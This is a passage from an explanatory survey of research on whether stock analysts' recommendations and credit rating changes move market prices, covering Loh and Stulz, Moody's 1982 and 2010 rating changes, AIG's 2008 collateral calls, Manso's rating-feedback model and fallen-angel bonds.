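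Scott Stickel (1995) tried to separate the effect of new information from that of temporary price pressure, using 16,957 rating changes from 1988 to 1991. The strength of the recommendation, the size of the company and a simultaneous change in the analyst's earnings forecast were associated with price effects that appeared permanent. The analyst's reputation, the size of the brokerage firm and the number of grades by which the rating changed were associated with effects that appeared temporary. An earnings forecast gives investors new information for valuing a stock, whereas an analyst's fame or a broker's size mainly brings a recommendation more readers. Stickel's results suggest that part of a well-known analyst's effect is price pressure. It is less obvious why a two-grade change should have a more temporary effect than a strong rating, since both express a firm opinion.

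### Do analysts merely follow the news?

Womack and Stickel wrote before researchers routinely used minute-by-minute prices. With daily data, it is hard to tell whether an analyst's noon report moved the price or followed news that had moved it at ten.

Altinkiliç and Hansen (2009), in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, looked at prices within the day and concluded that analysts usually upgraded after good news and downgraded after bad news, which they called piggybacking. In about the half hour around a daytime announcement, prices changed by an average of 0.03% for upgrades and −0.03% for downgrades. Most of the day's price change had come earlier. On this view, the recommendations contained no information for investors and did not influence prices.

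The conclusion depends on knowing when each recommendation came out. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, checked the times in I/B/E/S, a widely used database, for companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2002 to 2007. They searched newswires for 3,993 recommendation changes that the database placed within trading hours. They found about 540, and 305 of those had appeared on the newswire before the time in the database. The average delay was 2.4 hours, and most of the delayed recommendations had come out before the market opened. One cause was that I/B/E/S had received files from brokers in batches and recorded the time each batch arrived.

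Based on the database's times, the upgrades in this group moved prices by an average of −0.07% in 30 minutes, and the downgrades by −0.09%. Based on the newswires' times, the averages were +1.83% and −2.10%.

A late time stamp can hide an upgrade's effect on the price. Suppose an analyst upgrades a share at 10:00 and its price rises from 100 to 101.83 by 10:15, but the database records the upgrade at 12:24. A researcher who measures the price from 12:09 to 12:39 finds no reaction. Looking further back, the researcher sees that the price rose two hours before the recorded time, so the analyst appears to have followed earlier news even though the upgrade itself caused the rise.

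Busse and Green's *Market efficiency in real time* (2002) measured how quickly share prices adjusted to analysts' views relayed on Morning Call and Midday Call, two segments that the television channel CNBC broadcast while the exchanges were open. The sample was 322 reports on 84 trading days in 2000, according to Alpha Architect's *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011). Prices began to move within seconds of a share's first mention and fully reflected positive reports within a minute, during which the pace of trading doubled. People who bought within 15 seconds of a positive report on Midday Call made small profits. The speed does not show why they bought, because a trader who expects other viewers to buy has as much reason to hurry as one who has learned something about the company.

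The corrected figures probably overstate the effect of a typical recommendation. They rest on 112 upgrades and 124 downgrades found on newswires, which are more likely to carry a recommendation that comes from a prominent broker or has already moved the price. So Bradley and colleagues also looked at the daytime recommendation changes they could not find on the newswires. They suspected that many of these had also come out before the market opened, and the shares had indeed moved overnight, by 0.82% for upgrades and −0.84% for downgrades. These effects are less than half as large as the corrected ones, and they are also open to the original objection, because company news released overnight could move prices in the same way. Excluding days with earnings announcements or companies' own earnings forecasts made little difference, but days with other kinds of news remained in the sample.

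Comparing recommendations with the news before them gives better evidence against piggybacking. *Do Analyst Stock Recommendations Piggyback on Recent Corporate News?* (2015) used a large database of company news from 2003 to 2010 and found that only 27.9% of recommendation changes matched the direction of the preceding news. Many analysts who write after an announcement evidently disagree with the market's reaction to it or are writing about something else. Bradley and colleagues also found that recommendations issued in the three days before an earnings announcement, which could not have been repeating the results, were twice as likely to coincide with a sudden price move as those issued in the three days after.

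### Why most recommendations have no visible effect

Loh and Stulz accepted that piggybacking inflates the usual estimates and tried to remove it. They excluded the three days around each quarterly earnings announcement, then the three days around any guidance, which is an earnings forecast from the company itself. Finally, they dropped days on which more than one analyst changed a recommendation, because these clusters often follow company news. The table gives the average two-day abnormal return for changes of one grade.

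| Days included | Downgrades | Upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| All days | −3.55% | +2.50% |
| Excluding earnings announcements | −2.98% | +2.07% |
| Also excluding guidance | −1.91% | +2.05% |
| Also excluding days with several analysts | −1.56% | +1.91% |

More than half of the apparent effect of downgrades came from days with other news, compared with about a quarter of the effect of upgrades. Guidance accounts for most of the difference, presumably because analysts often downgrade a company that has just warned of poor results. The last exclusion may go too far, because if one analyst's downgrade persuades a second to follow on the same day, the method discards a case in which an opinion had influence.

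Loh and Stulz then asked how often a single recommendation had an effect that investors could see. They called a recommendation change influential if the price moved in the expected direction by more than 1.96 × √2 times the share's daily noise, where the √2 allows for the two-day window. A share with daily noise of 2.5%, about the average in their sample, would have to move by 6.9%. The median one-grade downgrade came with a fall of only 1.15%. Citigroup's 6.9% fall after Meredith Whitney's downgrade would have been borderline for a share that noisy.

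By this standard, 11.7% of changes were influential, slightly more than in the first version of the study. By chance alone, about 5% of changes should pass the threshold, half of them in the wrong direction. When the same test was applied to the same analysts' changes in earnings forecasts, only about 5% were influential, or about 10% when issued with a recommendation. Loh and Stulz suspect that this is because a recommendation is a clear call to buy or sell, which the press is more likely to report.

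Noise can explain why about a third of prices moved against the recommendation. Noise of 2.5% a day amounts to 3.5% over two days. If every one-grade downgrade lowered the price by exactly 1.56% and the noise followed a bell curve, 33% of the shares would still rise, and in the sample 33.7% did. But under the same assumptions, only about 6% of downgrades would be influential. The share in the data is higher, which suggests that a minority of recommendations have much larger effects than the rest, although extreme days, which are more common than a bell curve predicts, must account for some of the difference.

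Shorter windows make individual effects easier to see. Daily noise of 2.5%, spread evenly over the trading day, is about 0.5% in each quarter of an hour. Bradley and colleagues looked for jumps, 15-minute price changes far outside a share's recent range. Jumps occurred in 0.44% of all intervals. The study compared recommendations with companies' own announcements.

| Announcement | Coincided with a jump | Excluding overlapping announcements |
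|---|---|---|
| Analyst's recommendation | 28.3% | 25.0% |
| Quarterly earnings | 36.3% | 16.3% |
| Company guidance | 39.1% | 10.5% |

Bradley and colleagues conclude that recommendations are more influential than earnings announcements or guidance, although the first column suggests the opposite. The researchers acknowledge that the second column leaves out many of the most important company announcements, because companies often publish earnings and guidance together. They also ran a regression that kept the overlapping announcements and estimated the contribution of each kind separately, and recommendations again ranked first. However, the comparison is of the odds of a sudden move, and investors can anticipate the date of an earnings report and much of its content in a way they cannot anticipate an upgrade.

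### Which analysts and companies

A quarter of the analysts in Loh and Stulz's sample who had changed at least five recommendations never made an influential change. Loh and Stulz take this as a sign that only some analysts have the necessary skill, but luck could explain much of the result. If each change had an 11.7% chance of being influential, an analyst who made 11 changes would have a 25% chance of making no influential ones.

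The study's other evidence of differences between analysts is better. An analyst who had been influential before was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be influential again, other things being equal. Being ranked as a star in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll added nearly 4 points. Moving away from the consensus of other analysts added 2.7 points, and publishing an earnings forecast at the same time added 2.2. These differences are substantial when the average is 11.7%, but even star analysts usually failed to move the price visibly. The study's figures imply that about 15% of their rating changes were influential, compared with 11% for everyone else.

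Recommendations were more often influential for small companies, companies whose value depended on future growth, and companies that few analysts covered or whose prospects analysts disagreed on. Investors have less information about such companies, so an extra opinion should be more useful to them. They would also be more easily persuaded by a confident analyst, whether or not the analyst had good evidence.

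A change in American law offers some evidence of where analysts' influence came from. Before August 2000, company executives could tell favoured analysts things they had not told the public. Regulation Fair Disclosure banned the practice. The share of recommendations that were influential then rose by more than 3 percentage points, when it should have fallen if influence had depended mainly on private tips. Better record-keeping might have contributed, since a wrong date hides a recommendation's effect, but the increase remained when Loh and Stulz left out the first three years of data. Analysts who moved prices after 2000 must mostly have done so by interpreting facts that others could also obtain, or because others listened to them.

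### Information or influence?

Star analysts could move prices more often because they understand companies better, because more investors read them, or because each reader expects the others to react. Loh and Stulz point out that the ranking itself may be partly a result of past influence, since an analyst whose calls visibly move prices is more likely to win votes.

Some evidence suggests that recommendations move prices because they contain information. Loh and Stulz cite a study by Lily Fang and Ayako Yasuda that found star analysts' recommendations more profitable than other analysts'. *The Information Content of Analysts' Recommendations Revisited* (Bradley, Clarke and colleagues, 2016) tracked prices after recommendations that caused jumps. Among these, star analysts' upgrades raised prices by 3.22% in the first 15 minutes and another 0.18% over the next two and a half hours. Their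 downgrades lowered prices by 3.48% and then another 0.29% over the same periods. In the following hour and a quarter, upgraded shares slipped by 0.02% and downgraded shares recovered 0.09%, so almost none of the initial move had reversed within four hours. That is too short a time to rule out price pressure, because the price effects of *Mad Money* took months to fade.

Other findings suggest that attention matters. Stickel found that the effect of reputation was temporary. In Loh and Stulz's sample, analysts with a record of accurate earnings forecasts were barely more influential than those without one. This is odd if investors were responding mainly to expertise, though forecasting next year's earnings is a different skill from judging what a company is worth. New facts can hardly explain the effect of Whitney's downgrade of Citigroup, since it echoed earlier reports.

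Loh and Stulz suggest an explanation between the two. Investors may rely on one simple story about a company and ignore conflicting evidence until someone persuades them to switch to another. After influential recommendations, trading and price swings increased for the next three months, and other analysts changed their own ratings sooner. A recommendation that prompts such a switch can make the price more accurate without adding any facts. It could also replace a good story with a bad one, and the trading records would look much the same.

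One way to tell the difference is to check the analyst's view against something the recommendation cannot easily affect, such as a retailer's sales over the following year. This works less well for a company that depends on its lenders' confidence. On 15 August 2007 Kenneth Bruce, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, downgraded the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial and questioned whether it could cope with the worsening credit crunch. Its shares fell 13% that day. If the fall made other institutions less willing to lend to Countrywide, the downgrade helped cause the trouble Bruce had warned of, and the company's later results would be a poor guide to how much he had known.

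## Credit ratings that changed when the borrower had not

Analysts usually downgrade a share for a reason that may itself move the price, so the effect of the downgrade is hard to isolate. Most research on credit ratings has the same problem. In 1982 and 2010, however, the rating agency Moody's changed many ratings at once for reasons unrelated to the borrowers, so any price response was not a reaction to news about those companies and cities.

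### What a rating forecasts

Moody's scale runs from Aaa, for minimal risk, down through Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and Ca to C. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 subdivide each grade from Aa to Caa, so A1 is one step, or notch, better than A2. Ratings of Baa3 and above are investment grade, and lower ratings are speculative grade. Many investors have rules that refer to this distinction. Moody's two main competitors, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, use similar scales.

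Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2016) describes ratings as "forward-looking opinions of the relative credit risks" of debts. A long-term rating reflects both the chance that the borrower will default and how much lenders would then lose. A bond with a 2% chance of default and a 50% loss on default has an expected loss of 1%, the same as a bond with a 1% chance of losing everything. Moody's (2010) said it also wants its global ratings to predict absolute risk, so that bonds with the same rating have similar average losses over long periods, whatever kind of borrower issued them. A single default is therefore weak evidence about whether a rating was right.

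A rating is directly relevant to a bond's price, although it does not forecast that price. Most bonds pay fixed sums, so investors will pay less for a bond if they think the borrower has become riskier. The lower price raises the yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds the bond until it is repaid. When a ten-year bond's yield falls by 0.10 percentage points, its price rises by a little under 1%.

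### Ordinary upgrades and downgrades

Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich (1992), in *The Effect of Bond Rating Agency Announcements on Bond and Stock Prices*, ran event studies on rating changes by Moody's and S&P, and on additions to S&P's Credit Watch list, which warns that a rating may soon change. Bond prices moved on upgrades and downgrades, and also on additions to the watch list once the researchers separated the surprises from the additions that investors probably expected. The results weakened when the researchers excluded announcements that coincided with other news.

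Share prices react mainly to bad news from the agencies. Kim notes in *Bankruptcy Probability Changes and the Differential Informativeness of Bond Upgrades and Downgrades* that three early studies, including one by Hand and colleagues, found that shares fell on downgrades but did not respond to upgrades. Faychuk (2016) collects three explanations from earlier research in a preliminary draft of *Credit Ratings Overreliance in Municipal Bonds Market*. Agencies may look harder for trouble than for improvement, because missing a deterioration damages their reputation more. Companies publicise their own good news, so an upgrade often arrives after investors have heard the reasons for it. Downgrades can also force some investors to sell, while upgrades don't force anyone to buy.

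Followill and Martell (1997), in *Bond Review and Rating Change Announcements*, found that a company's shares fell significantly when a rating agency announced that it was reviewing the company for a possible downgrade, but hardly moved when the downgrade followed.

More recent downgrades have also had visible effects. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, studied 1,180 rating events in the American corporate bond market from 2003 to 2014. Before the financial crisis, the average fall in bond prices was no larger than the cost of trading. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made agencies easier to sue, reactions became larger for companies with simple businesses (−0.71% to −1.11% for bonds and −1.82% to −2.46% for shares, depending on the measure of simplicity). The pattern held when they excluded events that overlapped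 with earnings or merger announcements, and when they excluded those that crossed the investment-grade line.

Even so, none of these studies can separate the effect of the rating from that of the news behind it. Excluding days with other announcements does not solve this, because investors may still be reacting to news from earlier in the week, and an agency has little reason to downgrade a company when there is no news about it. Researchers need cases in which the rating changes but the borrower's creditworthiness does not.

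### The finer grades of 1982

In April 1982 Moody's added the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to its letter grades for corporate bonds. A company that had been rated A in March became A1, A2 or A3. According to *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000), Moody's did this for all bonds at once, without warning, and not in response to any change in the companies' risks.

Kliger and Sarig compared companies that had shared a letter rating. Investors who knew only that a company was rated A had to guess where it stood within the grade. Nobody could observe those guesses, so Kliger and Sarig estimated which of the new ratings were better or worse than investors expected. They then compared changes in bond yields from the end of March to the end of April. Yields fell for companies whose new rating was better than expected and rose for those whose rating was worse.

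Better-than-expected ratings raised the value of a company's debt and lowered the value of its shares, leaving the value of the whole company unchanged. This follows from how lenders and shareholders divide a company's value. If a company owes 80 and will be worth either 120 or 80, with equal odds, lenders get 80 in both cases, and shareholders get 40 or nothing, an average of 20. If the company will instead be worth either 150 or 50, its average value is still 100, but lenders get 80 or 50, an average of 65, and shareholders get 70 or nothing, an average of 35. An investor who thought the company was the riskier kind and learns it is the safer kind should pay 15 more for its debt and 15 less for its shares.

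The fall in share prices is good evidence that investors took the new ratings as information about risk. If bond prices had risen only because more funds were allowed to buy them, shareholders would have had no reason to value their shares less, since cheaper borrowing is good for a company. The public learned more about Moody's opinion of the borrowers in 1982, though the borrowers themselves had not changed.

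### The municipal bonds of 2010

American states, cities and school districts borrow by issuing municipal bonds, which rarely default. For decades Moody's rated these bonds on a separate scale, which ranked them by how close each borrower was to needing outside help. A city rated A2 was therefore a safer borrower than a company rated A2. In March 2010 Moody's announced that it would move about 70,000 municipal ratings onto its global scale, in stages over four weeks that spring. It published the conversion in advance. The table shows how many notches ratings rose for three groups of bonds. A state or local government backs general obligation bonds with its full taxing power.

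| Old rating | General obligation | Special taxes, such as hotel taxes | Hospitals, housing, private universities, toll roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aa1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aa2, Aa3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Baa1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Baa2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Baa3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ba1 and below | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moody's raised California's rating from Baa1 to A1 and Illinois's from A2 to Aa3, but told investors not to treat the new ratings as upgrades because its opinion of the borrowers had not changed. The borrowers' finances were getting worse. Governing's *A Facelift for Muni Bonds* (2010) called it the financial paradox of the year that governments in their worst financial mess in decades were about to receive higher ratings.

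Yields on the upgraded bonds still fell. In *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) compared these bonds with bonds whose ratings had not changed. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. If yields fell by 0.40 percentage points on upgraded bonds and by 0.30 on the rest, the method would attribute 0.10 to the new ratings and the other 0.30 to market-wide changes. Houben's *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing (Digest summary)* (2019) reports that upgraded bonds earned positive abnormal returns around the dates of the conversion, and that yields fell most for bonds with the largest upgrades.

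The two groups differed, however. Most bonds that kept their ratings either had a top rating already or came from borrowers such as hospitals. The largest upgrades went to governments with middling ratings, whose yields would also have fallen most if investors had become less nervous about risk as the recession eased. The timing of the upgrades is therefore better evidence than their size, because investors' mood in general would not have improved on Moody's schedule.

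Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015) also checked S&P's ratings in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, a draft they later revised for publication. S&P had no separate municipal scale to abandon. If the upgraded governments had really become safer, S&P should have raised its ratings of them too, but its ratings showed no significant difference between them and the other governments.

### Borrowing and jobs

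Adelino and colleagues then followed new bond issues for three years on either side of the conversion. Yields on new bonds fell by about 0.10 percentage points more for upgraded issuers than for the others, and the size of their issues grew by 11% more. The differences were larger when the researchers added up all the issues in each county, at 0.32 to 0.42 points in yield and 22% in volume. The smaller estimates are more trustworthy because they compare each issuer with its own past, whereas a county's average also shifts when issuers start or stop borrowing.

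The upgrades had large effects on local economies. Counties where every issuer was upgraded had about 6% more local government jobs, about 3% more private jobs and about 10% more wage income than counties where none was. The extra private jobs were mostly in shops, restaurants, schools and health care, which depend on local spending, rather than in manufacturing. The two groups of counties had followed similar paths in the two years before the conversion. The counties without upgrades later closed some of the gap in government jobs.

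Lower interest payments alone cannot explain this. The average bond issue was $4.5 million, so a saving of 0.10 percentage points comes to $4,500 a year. The new money must have come mainly from extra borrowing, and the published version by Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) attributes the higher spending to governments being able to borrow more. It estimates that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each additional job cost $20,000 a year.

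Some of the draft's estimated 10% effect on income probably reflects other differences between the counties. Wages would have to rise a great deal for total pay to grow by 10% when private employment grew by 3%. When the researchers kept only places with Moody's ratings, the effect on private jobs dropped to 1%, but the effect on income stayed at about 10%. The direction of the effect on government jobs is more believable, since it was the same in that narrower sample and local governments were laying people off for lack of money.

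Higher ratings may also have led some governments to disclose less. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* found that municipalities published less financial information after they were upgraded, which would leave investors more dependent on the ratings.

### Why did investors respond?

The 2010 conversion contained much less news than the finer grades of 1982. Moody's had published a full mapping between the two scales in 2007, according to Faychuk, and had planned to convert the ratings in 2008 before the financial crisis intervened. Anyone could have looked up California's new rating weeks before it took effect. An investor who did would have had no reason to react on the day. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* (2021) therefore disputes Cornaggia and colleagues' interpretation and argues that investors were responding to the label itself.

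California's bonds illustrate the point, although one state is weak evidence. The state's ten-year bonds yielded 1.48 percentage points more than top-rated municipal bonds on 15 March 2010, the day before Moody's announcement. Faychuk reports that the gap had narrowed by 0.20 points by early April, when the agencies began to convert their ratings, and by another 0.22 points by 27 April. Fitch was making a similar conversion at the time. If investors had understood the announcements and thought they mattered, most of the narrowing should have come immediately.

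Investors' trust in the label did not necessarily make prices less accurate. Many owners of municipal bonds are private individuals, and any who assumed that an A2 city was as risky as an A2 company had been demanding too high a yield. The new rating corrected that mistake without their having to read a conversion table. As with EntreMed's shares, the information was public long before prices reflected it. The effect was strongest where investors had little other information. That fits this explanation, but it would also fit if investors followed ratings blindly because they had nothing else to go on.

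Some investors had evidently allowed for the difference in scales. *The interest cost of split-rated municipal bonds before and after Moody's recalibration* (Benson and Marks, 2022) examines bonds that Moody's and S&P rated differently. Investors ignored the S&P rating when it was the lower of the two before the 2010 recalibration but not afterward, as they might if they knew that Moody's had been the stricter judge of municipal bonds.

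Investors' rules could also have played a part, since a fund that may buy only bonds rated A3 or better could now buy California's. Adelino and colleagues report that an early version of Cornaggia and colleagues' study attributed part of the effect to lower regulatory costs. The published version concludes that ratings matter "apart from any regulatory implications", partly because individuals, who face no such rules, dominate the market. The conversion table supports this, since under its standard conversions no speculative-grade bond rose at all, so none crossed the most important threshold, into investment grade. But Puerto Rico moved from Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating, to A3, so a fund worried about having to sell after a future downgrade had less reason to avoid its bonds.

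To exclude the effect of rules entirely, a study has to use ratings issued before those rules existed. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied the first bond ratings, which John Moody published in a 1909 book on American railroads. No regulation or fund referred to them, and Moody had based them largely on published accounts. Yields still rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points on bonds that he rated worse than their prices implied, compared with other bonds of the same grade. The effect was smaller for railroads with leading bankers on their boards, because investors could rely on the bankers' reputations instead.

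Bernstein and colleagues think the simple letter ratings helped less expert investors understand complicated accounts. They add that a rating can move prices in this way and still be wrong. Within a few months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds with the same rating and advising readers to trade on the differences in yield. A trader who thought Moody had misjudged a railroad then had to take into account that other people were trading as if the rating were right.

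## Rating thresholds written into rules and contracts

John Moody's railroad ratings of 1909 could move prices only by changing what investors thought. A century later, rules and contracts could require investors to sell a bond, or a company to hand over cash, after a downgrade, whether or not they agreed with it. The American insurer AIG had agreed in many of its contracts to hand over cash if it was downgraded, and in September 2008 these terms helped bring it to the edge of bankruptcy.

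### AIG's collateral calls

An AIG subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The seller collects a regular fee and compensates the buyer if the bond defaults. Many of these swaps covered packages of mortgages and other loans. As the packages lost value, AIG had to give the buyers cash as collateral to guarantee that it could pay if the losses became final.

Many of the contracts also tied the collateral to AIG's own credit rating. Suppose a swap covers $1 billion of bonds, and AIG need not post collateral for the first $40 million of losses (4% of the amount covered) while its rating is AA. If the bonds lose $100 million of their value, AIG posts $60 million. If a downgrade then cancels the allowance, AIG must post another $40 million at once, even though the bonds' value has not changed.

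AIG had published an estimate that, as of 31 July 2008, a one-notch cut by both Moody's and S&P would allow up to $13.3 billion of additional collateral calls, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). On Monday 15 September, S&P cut AIG by three notches, from AA− to A−, and Moody's and Fitch each cut it by two, as PropertyCasualty360's *AIG Ratings Downgrade Hastens Struggle to Raise Funds* (2008) reported. Collateral calls on the swaps that covered packages of loans were $8.6 billion higher that day than on the previous Friday.

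AIG's 2008 annual report (*Form 10-K*) puts the expected cost of the downgrades at more than $20 billion in collateral and termination payments. The subsidiary had to find roughly $32 billion over about 15 days, partly because market values were still falling. Two banks had tried and failed to arrange a $75 billion private loan. On Tuesday the US Federal Reserve offered up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of the company.

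AIG was already in serious trouble before the downgrades. On the Friday it could not renew some of its short-term borrowing, and on the Monday it paid $5.2 billion to firms ending a separate arrangement in which they had borrowed securities from AIG against cash. It might have needed a rescue even with its old rating, but the rating clauses increased the amount it needed and left less time to raise it.

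It would be hard to measure the effect of the downgrades with an event study of AIG's shares, because most of the fall came before the announcement. The shares fell from $22.76 to $12.14 in the week before, and to $4.76 on the Monday, when the agencies acted only in the late afternoon. S&P had warned on Friday that it might cut the rating by up to three notches, and anyone who had read AIG's earlier estimate knew roughly what that would cost. Some of the earlier fall must therefore have reflected the collateral calls that traders expected. The low share price also made it harder for AIG to raise the capital that might have satisfied the agencies.

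### How one notch can force a sale

Bank capital rules can have a similar effect on the owner of a bond. Under the standard method in Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, a bank needed $4 million of its shareholders' money behind a $100 million loan to a company rated A−. If the company dropped one notch to BBB+, the requirement doubled to $8 million, whereas a one-notch cut from A+ to A left it unchanged. The downgrade to BBB+ made the loan more expensive to keep, though the bank did not have to sell it.

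Insurers face comparable rules for bonds, with the biggest jump at the line between investment and speculative grade. Fund mandates and bond indices often use the same line, so a downgrade can force a fund to sell a bond, either because its mandate requires the sale or because the bond leaves the index the fund tracks. Central banks set a minimum rating for the collateral they accept when lending to commercial banks, so a bond that drops below the minimum becomes less useful to every bank that holds it. To prevent this, the European Central Bank (ECB) promised in April 2020 to keep accepting bonds that had met its standard earlier that month, as long as they fell no more than two notches below investment grade.

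Kisgen and Strahan (2009), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, isolated the effect of such rules by studying a case in which the rules changed but the agencies' opinions did not. In February 2003 the SEC certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, for use in rules about bond investment. Investors could already read Dominion's ratings, but now they could also be used to meet regulatory requirements. Afterwards, a company's borrowing cost was 0.39 percentage points lower for each notch that Dominion rated it above the other agencies. The effect was larger near the investment-grade line.

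Dominion's favourable ratings accounted for most of the effect on yields. This fits an explanation based on rules better than the possibility that certification persuaded investors Dominion was a good judge of risk. An investor whose choices are limited by ratings gains from an extra rating mainly when it is higher than the rest. If investors had instead come to trust Dominion's judgement more, its unfavourable ratings should have raised yields about as much as its favourable ones lowered them.

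A 2005 change to the Lehman Brothers bond indices had a similar result. Lehman changed how it classified bonds on which the rating agencies disagreed, which moved some bonds from speculative to investment grade in the indices although no agency had changed its rating. A study cited in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) found that those bonds had positive abnormal returns after the announcement.

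### Two accurate ratings for the same company

AIG's downgrade reduced its ability to pay its debts, which is what a rating is supposed to forecast. Gustavo Manso built a mathematical model of this problem in which a company's interest payments rise when its rating falls. The owners keep paying as long as keeping the company is worth more to them than walking away, so higher interest leads them to default sooner. The rating agency aims only to assign the rating that matches the company's true probability of default.

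Suppose an agency gives a high rating to companies with less than a 2% chance of default and a low rating to those with more than a 10% chance. With a high rating, one company would pay little interest and have a 1% chance of default. With a low rating, it would pay much more and have a 15% chance. Either rating would be accurate once the agency published it, so both are fixed points, like the survival and failure of Merton's bank.

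Manso calls the two outcomes the soft-rating-agency and tough-rating-agency equilibria. Both give investors accurate ratings, but the soft one leads to fewer bankruptcies, so it is better for everybody. In Manso's main numerical example, the expected cost of bankruptcy is about 10% of the company's asset value if the agency is tough and close to zero if it is soft.

The model can also produce a sudden collapse. If the agency raises its standards slightly, the company pays more interest and its owners default sooner. The agency then has to raise its standards again to stay accurate, and the process may stop only when the company defaults. Even a small rise in market interest rates can eliminate the soft outcome, so that a company with a good rating is downgraded several notches or fails immediately.

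Not every company with a rating clause has two accurate ratings. The model has only one accurate rating policy if the company's interest payments are fixed, or if its cash flow grows or shrinks by random percentages with no tendency to return to a normal level. Manso's examples with two outcomes use cash flows that tend to return to a long-run average. The model therefore does not settle how many real companies have two accurate ratings, which is an empirical question.

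In a 2002 survey by Moody's, 87.5% of companies reported having rating clauses. The agencies struggled to decide how to treat these clauses after the energy company Enron, which had several, collapsed in late 2001. S&P explained that it usually ignored them: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Three years later it accepted that a company's exposure to such clauses could affect its rating from the start. Moody's began to run stress tests in which companies had to show they could survive a downgrade that triggered their clauses.

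Manso objects to both policies. Ignoring the clauses makes ratings inaccurate, because two companies with the same finances but different clauses have different chances of default. But a company that fails the stress test may not deserve a lower rating, because the test may show only that the company would default if the agency were tough. An agency that downgrades the company for this reason will cause the default.

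Competition between agencies can make matters worse. If a contract sets the interest rate by the lower of two ratings, one agency can force the tough outcome, and the other has to follow to stay accurate. If the contract uses the higher rating, only the soft outcome remains possible. The wording of a loan contract can therefore help determine which forecast comes true. Of 50 bank loans with rating clauses that one researcher checked, 22 used the highest rating, 20 used the lowest and 8 used an average.

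Manso defends having borrowers pay for their own ratings. An agency that collects a small fee for as long as a company survives has a reason to choose the soft outcome over the harsh one when both are accurate. The argument holds only if the agency cares much more about its reputation than about the fee. With a larger fee, it might publish an inaccurate favourable rating.

Companies seem to respond to downgrades in ways that affect their business. Bongaerts and Schlingemann (2022), in *The Real Effects of Ratings Actions*, found that companies were 45% more likely to sell assets after a downgrade than otherwise similar companies. The increase came mainly from sales meant to raise cash or repay debt rather than to run the business better. To check whether the company's troubles had caused both the downgrade and the sales, they repeated the test as if each downgrade had happened a year earlier.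 Agencies are slow to change ratings, so much of the bad news should already have been public by then, but the increase was only 1%. Trouble that worsened sharply just before the downgrade could still explain some of the result.

### Bonds that lose investment grade

Traders call a bond that drops from investment to speculative grade a fallen angel. In the early 2000s, American insurers held about 34% of investment-grade corporate bonds but only 8% of speculative-grade ones, which their regulators either prohibited or required them to back with much more capital. Many insurers therefore want to sell a fallen angel at the same time, and other insurers are poorly placed to buy it.

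*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2009) followed 1,179 bonds that were downgraded from investment grade to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. It used insurers' trade records to calculate abnormal returns, adjusted for changes in interest rates, share prices and the average yields on risky bonds. The median bond lost more than 11% in the first three weeks after its downgrade, but had recovered most of the loss by the sixteenth week.

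A reversal of that size suggests price pressure more than new information. Insurers with little spare capital were also more likely to sell. Bonds held mainly by these insurers had a median loss of more than 14% after five weeks, compared with less than 8% for bonds held by better-capitalised insurers.

Bonds downgraded to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, served as a control group. Their issuers had also received bad news, but insurers were under less pressure to sell. These bonds had no comparable reversal, and neither did bonds that investors sold in very large amounts for reasons unrelated to ratings. Price pressure from ordinary large sales usually fades within days, but prices took months to recover after downgrades below investment grade, presumably because dealers had to find new kinds of buyers. The version Ellul and colleagues published in 2011 adds that the effects appeared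 larger when insurers were in distress and other buyers were short of capital.

However, an earlier study by Brent Ambrose, Kelly Cai and Jean Helwege found that insurers sold only a small share of their holdings. Ellul and colleagues accept this but argue that even modest sales can move prices when few people want to buy. Another difficulty is that sales around a downgrade often coincide with bad news. To reduce this problem, *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* studies only companies whose shares had not reacted significantly to the downgrade. This filter is useful but imperfect. As in 1982, bad news for lenders can be good news for shareholders, so a steady share price does not rule out news for bondholders.

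The European Central Bank's *Understanding what happens when "angels fall"* (2020) reports milder effects. The price of insuring a company's debt with credit default swaps generally rose well before an agency first moved the company below investment grade and changed little immediately afterwards. Once the last agency had downgraded the company, the price fell part of the way back. Funds reduced their holdings of fallen angels around the time of the downgrade, but they had some freedom to spread out their sales. Index compilers define investment grade differently, so a bond may leave one index and stay in another, and 93% of passive funds hold only a selection of the bonds in their index.

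The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An insurer that has to sell a bond does not have to trade credit default swaps, so forced selling could lower the bond's price while swap prices barely moved. The ECB therefore also looked at the gap between bond yields and swap prices. It found no general sign of unusual trouble in the bond market after downgrades, although there was some during the pandemic. The partial recovery after the last downgrade also resembles the reversal in the American study, and the ECB takes it as a sign that the bonds were undervalued then.

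Traders may sell before a downgrade because they expect forced sales, so an early price fall does not show that the threshold is harmless. The ECB warns that past experience may be a poor guide to a crisis in which many companies are downgraded at once.

Most fallen angels survived. In 20 years of Moody's data, nearly a quarter returned to investment grade, almost half stayed in speculative grade and 12% defaulted. They issued fewer bonds after the downgrade, though some had borrowed in advance because they expected it.

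### Companies just above the line

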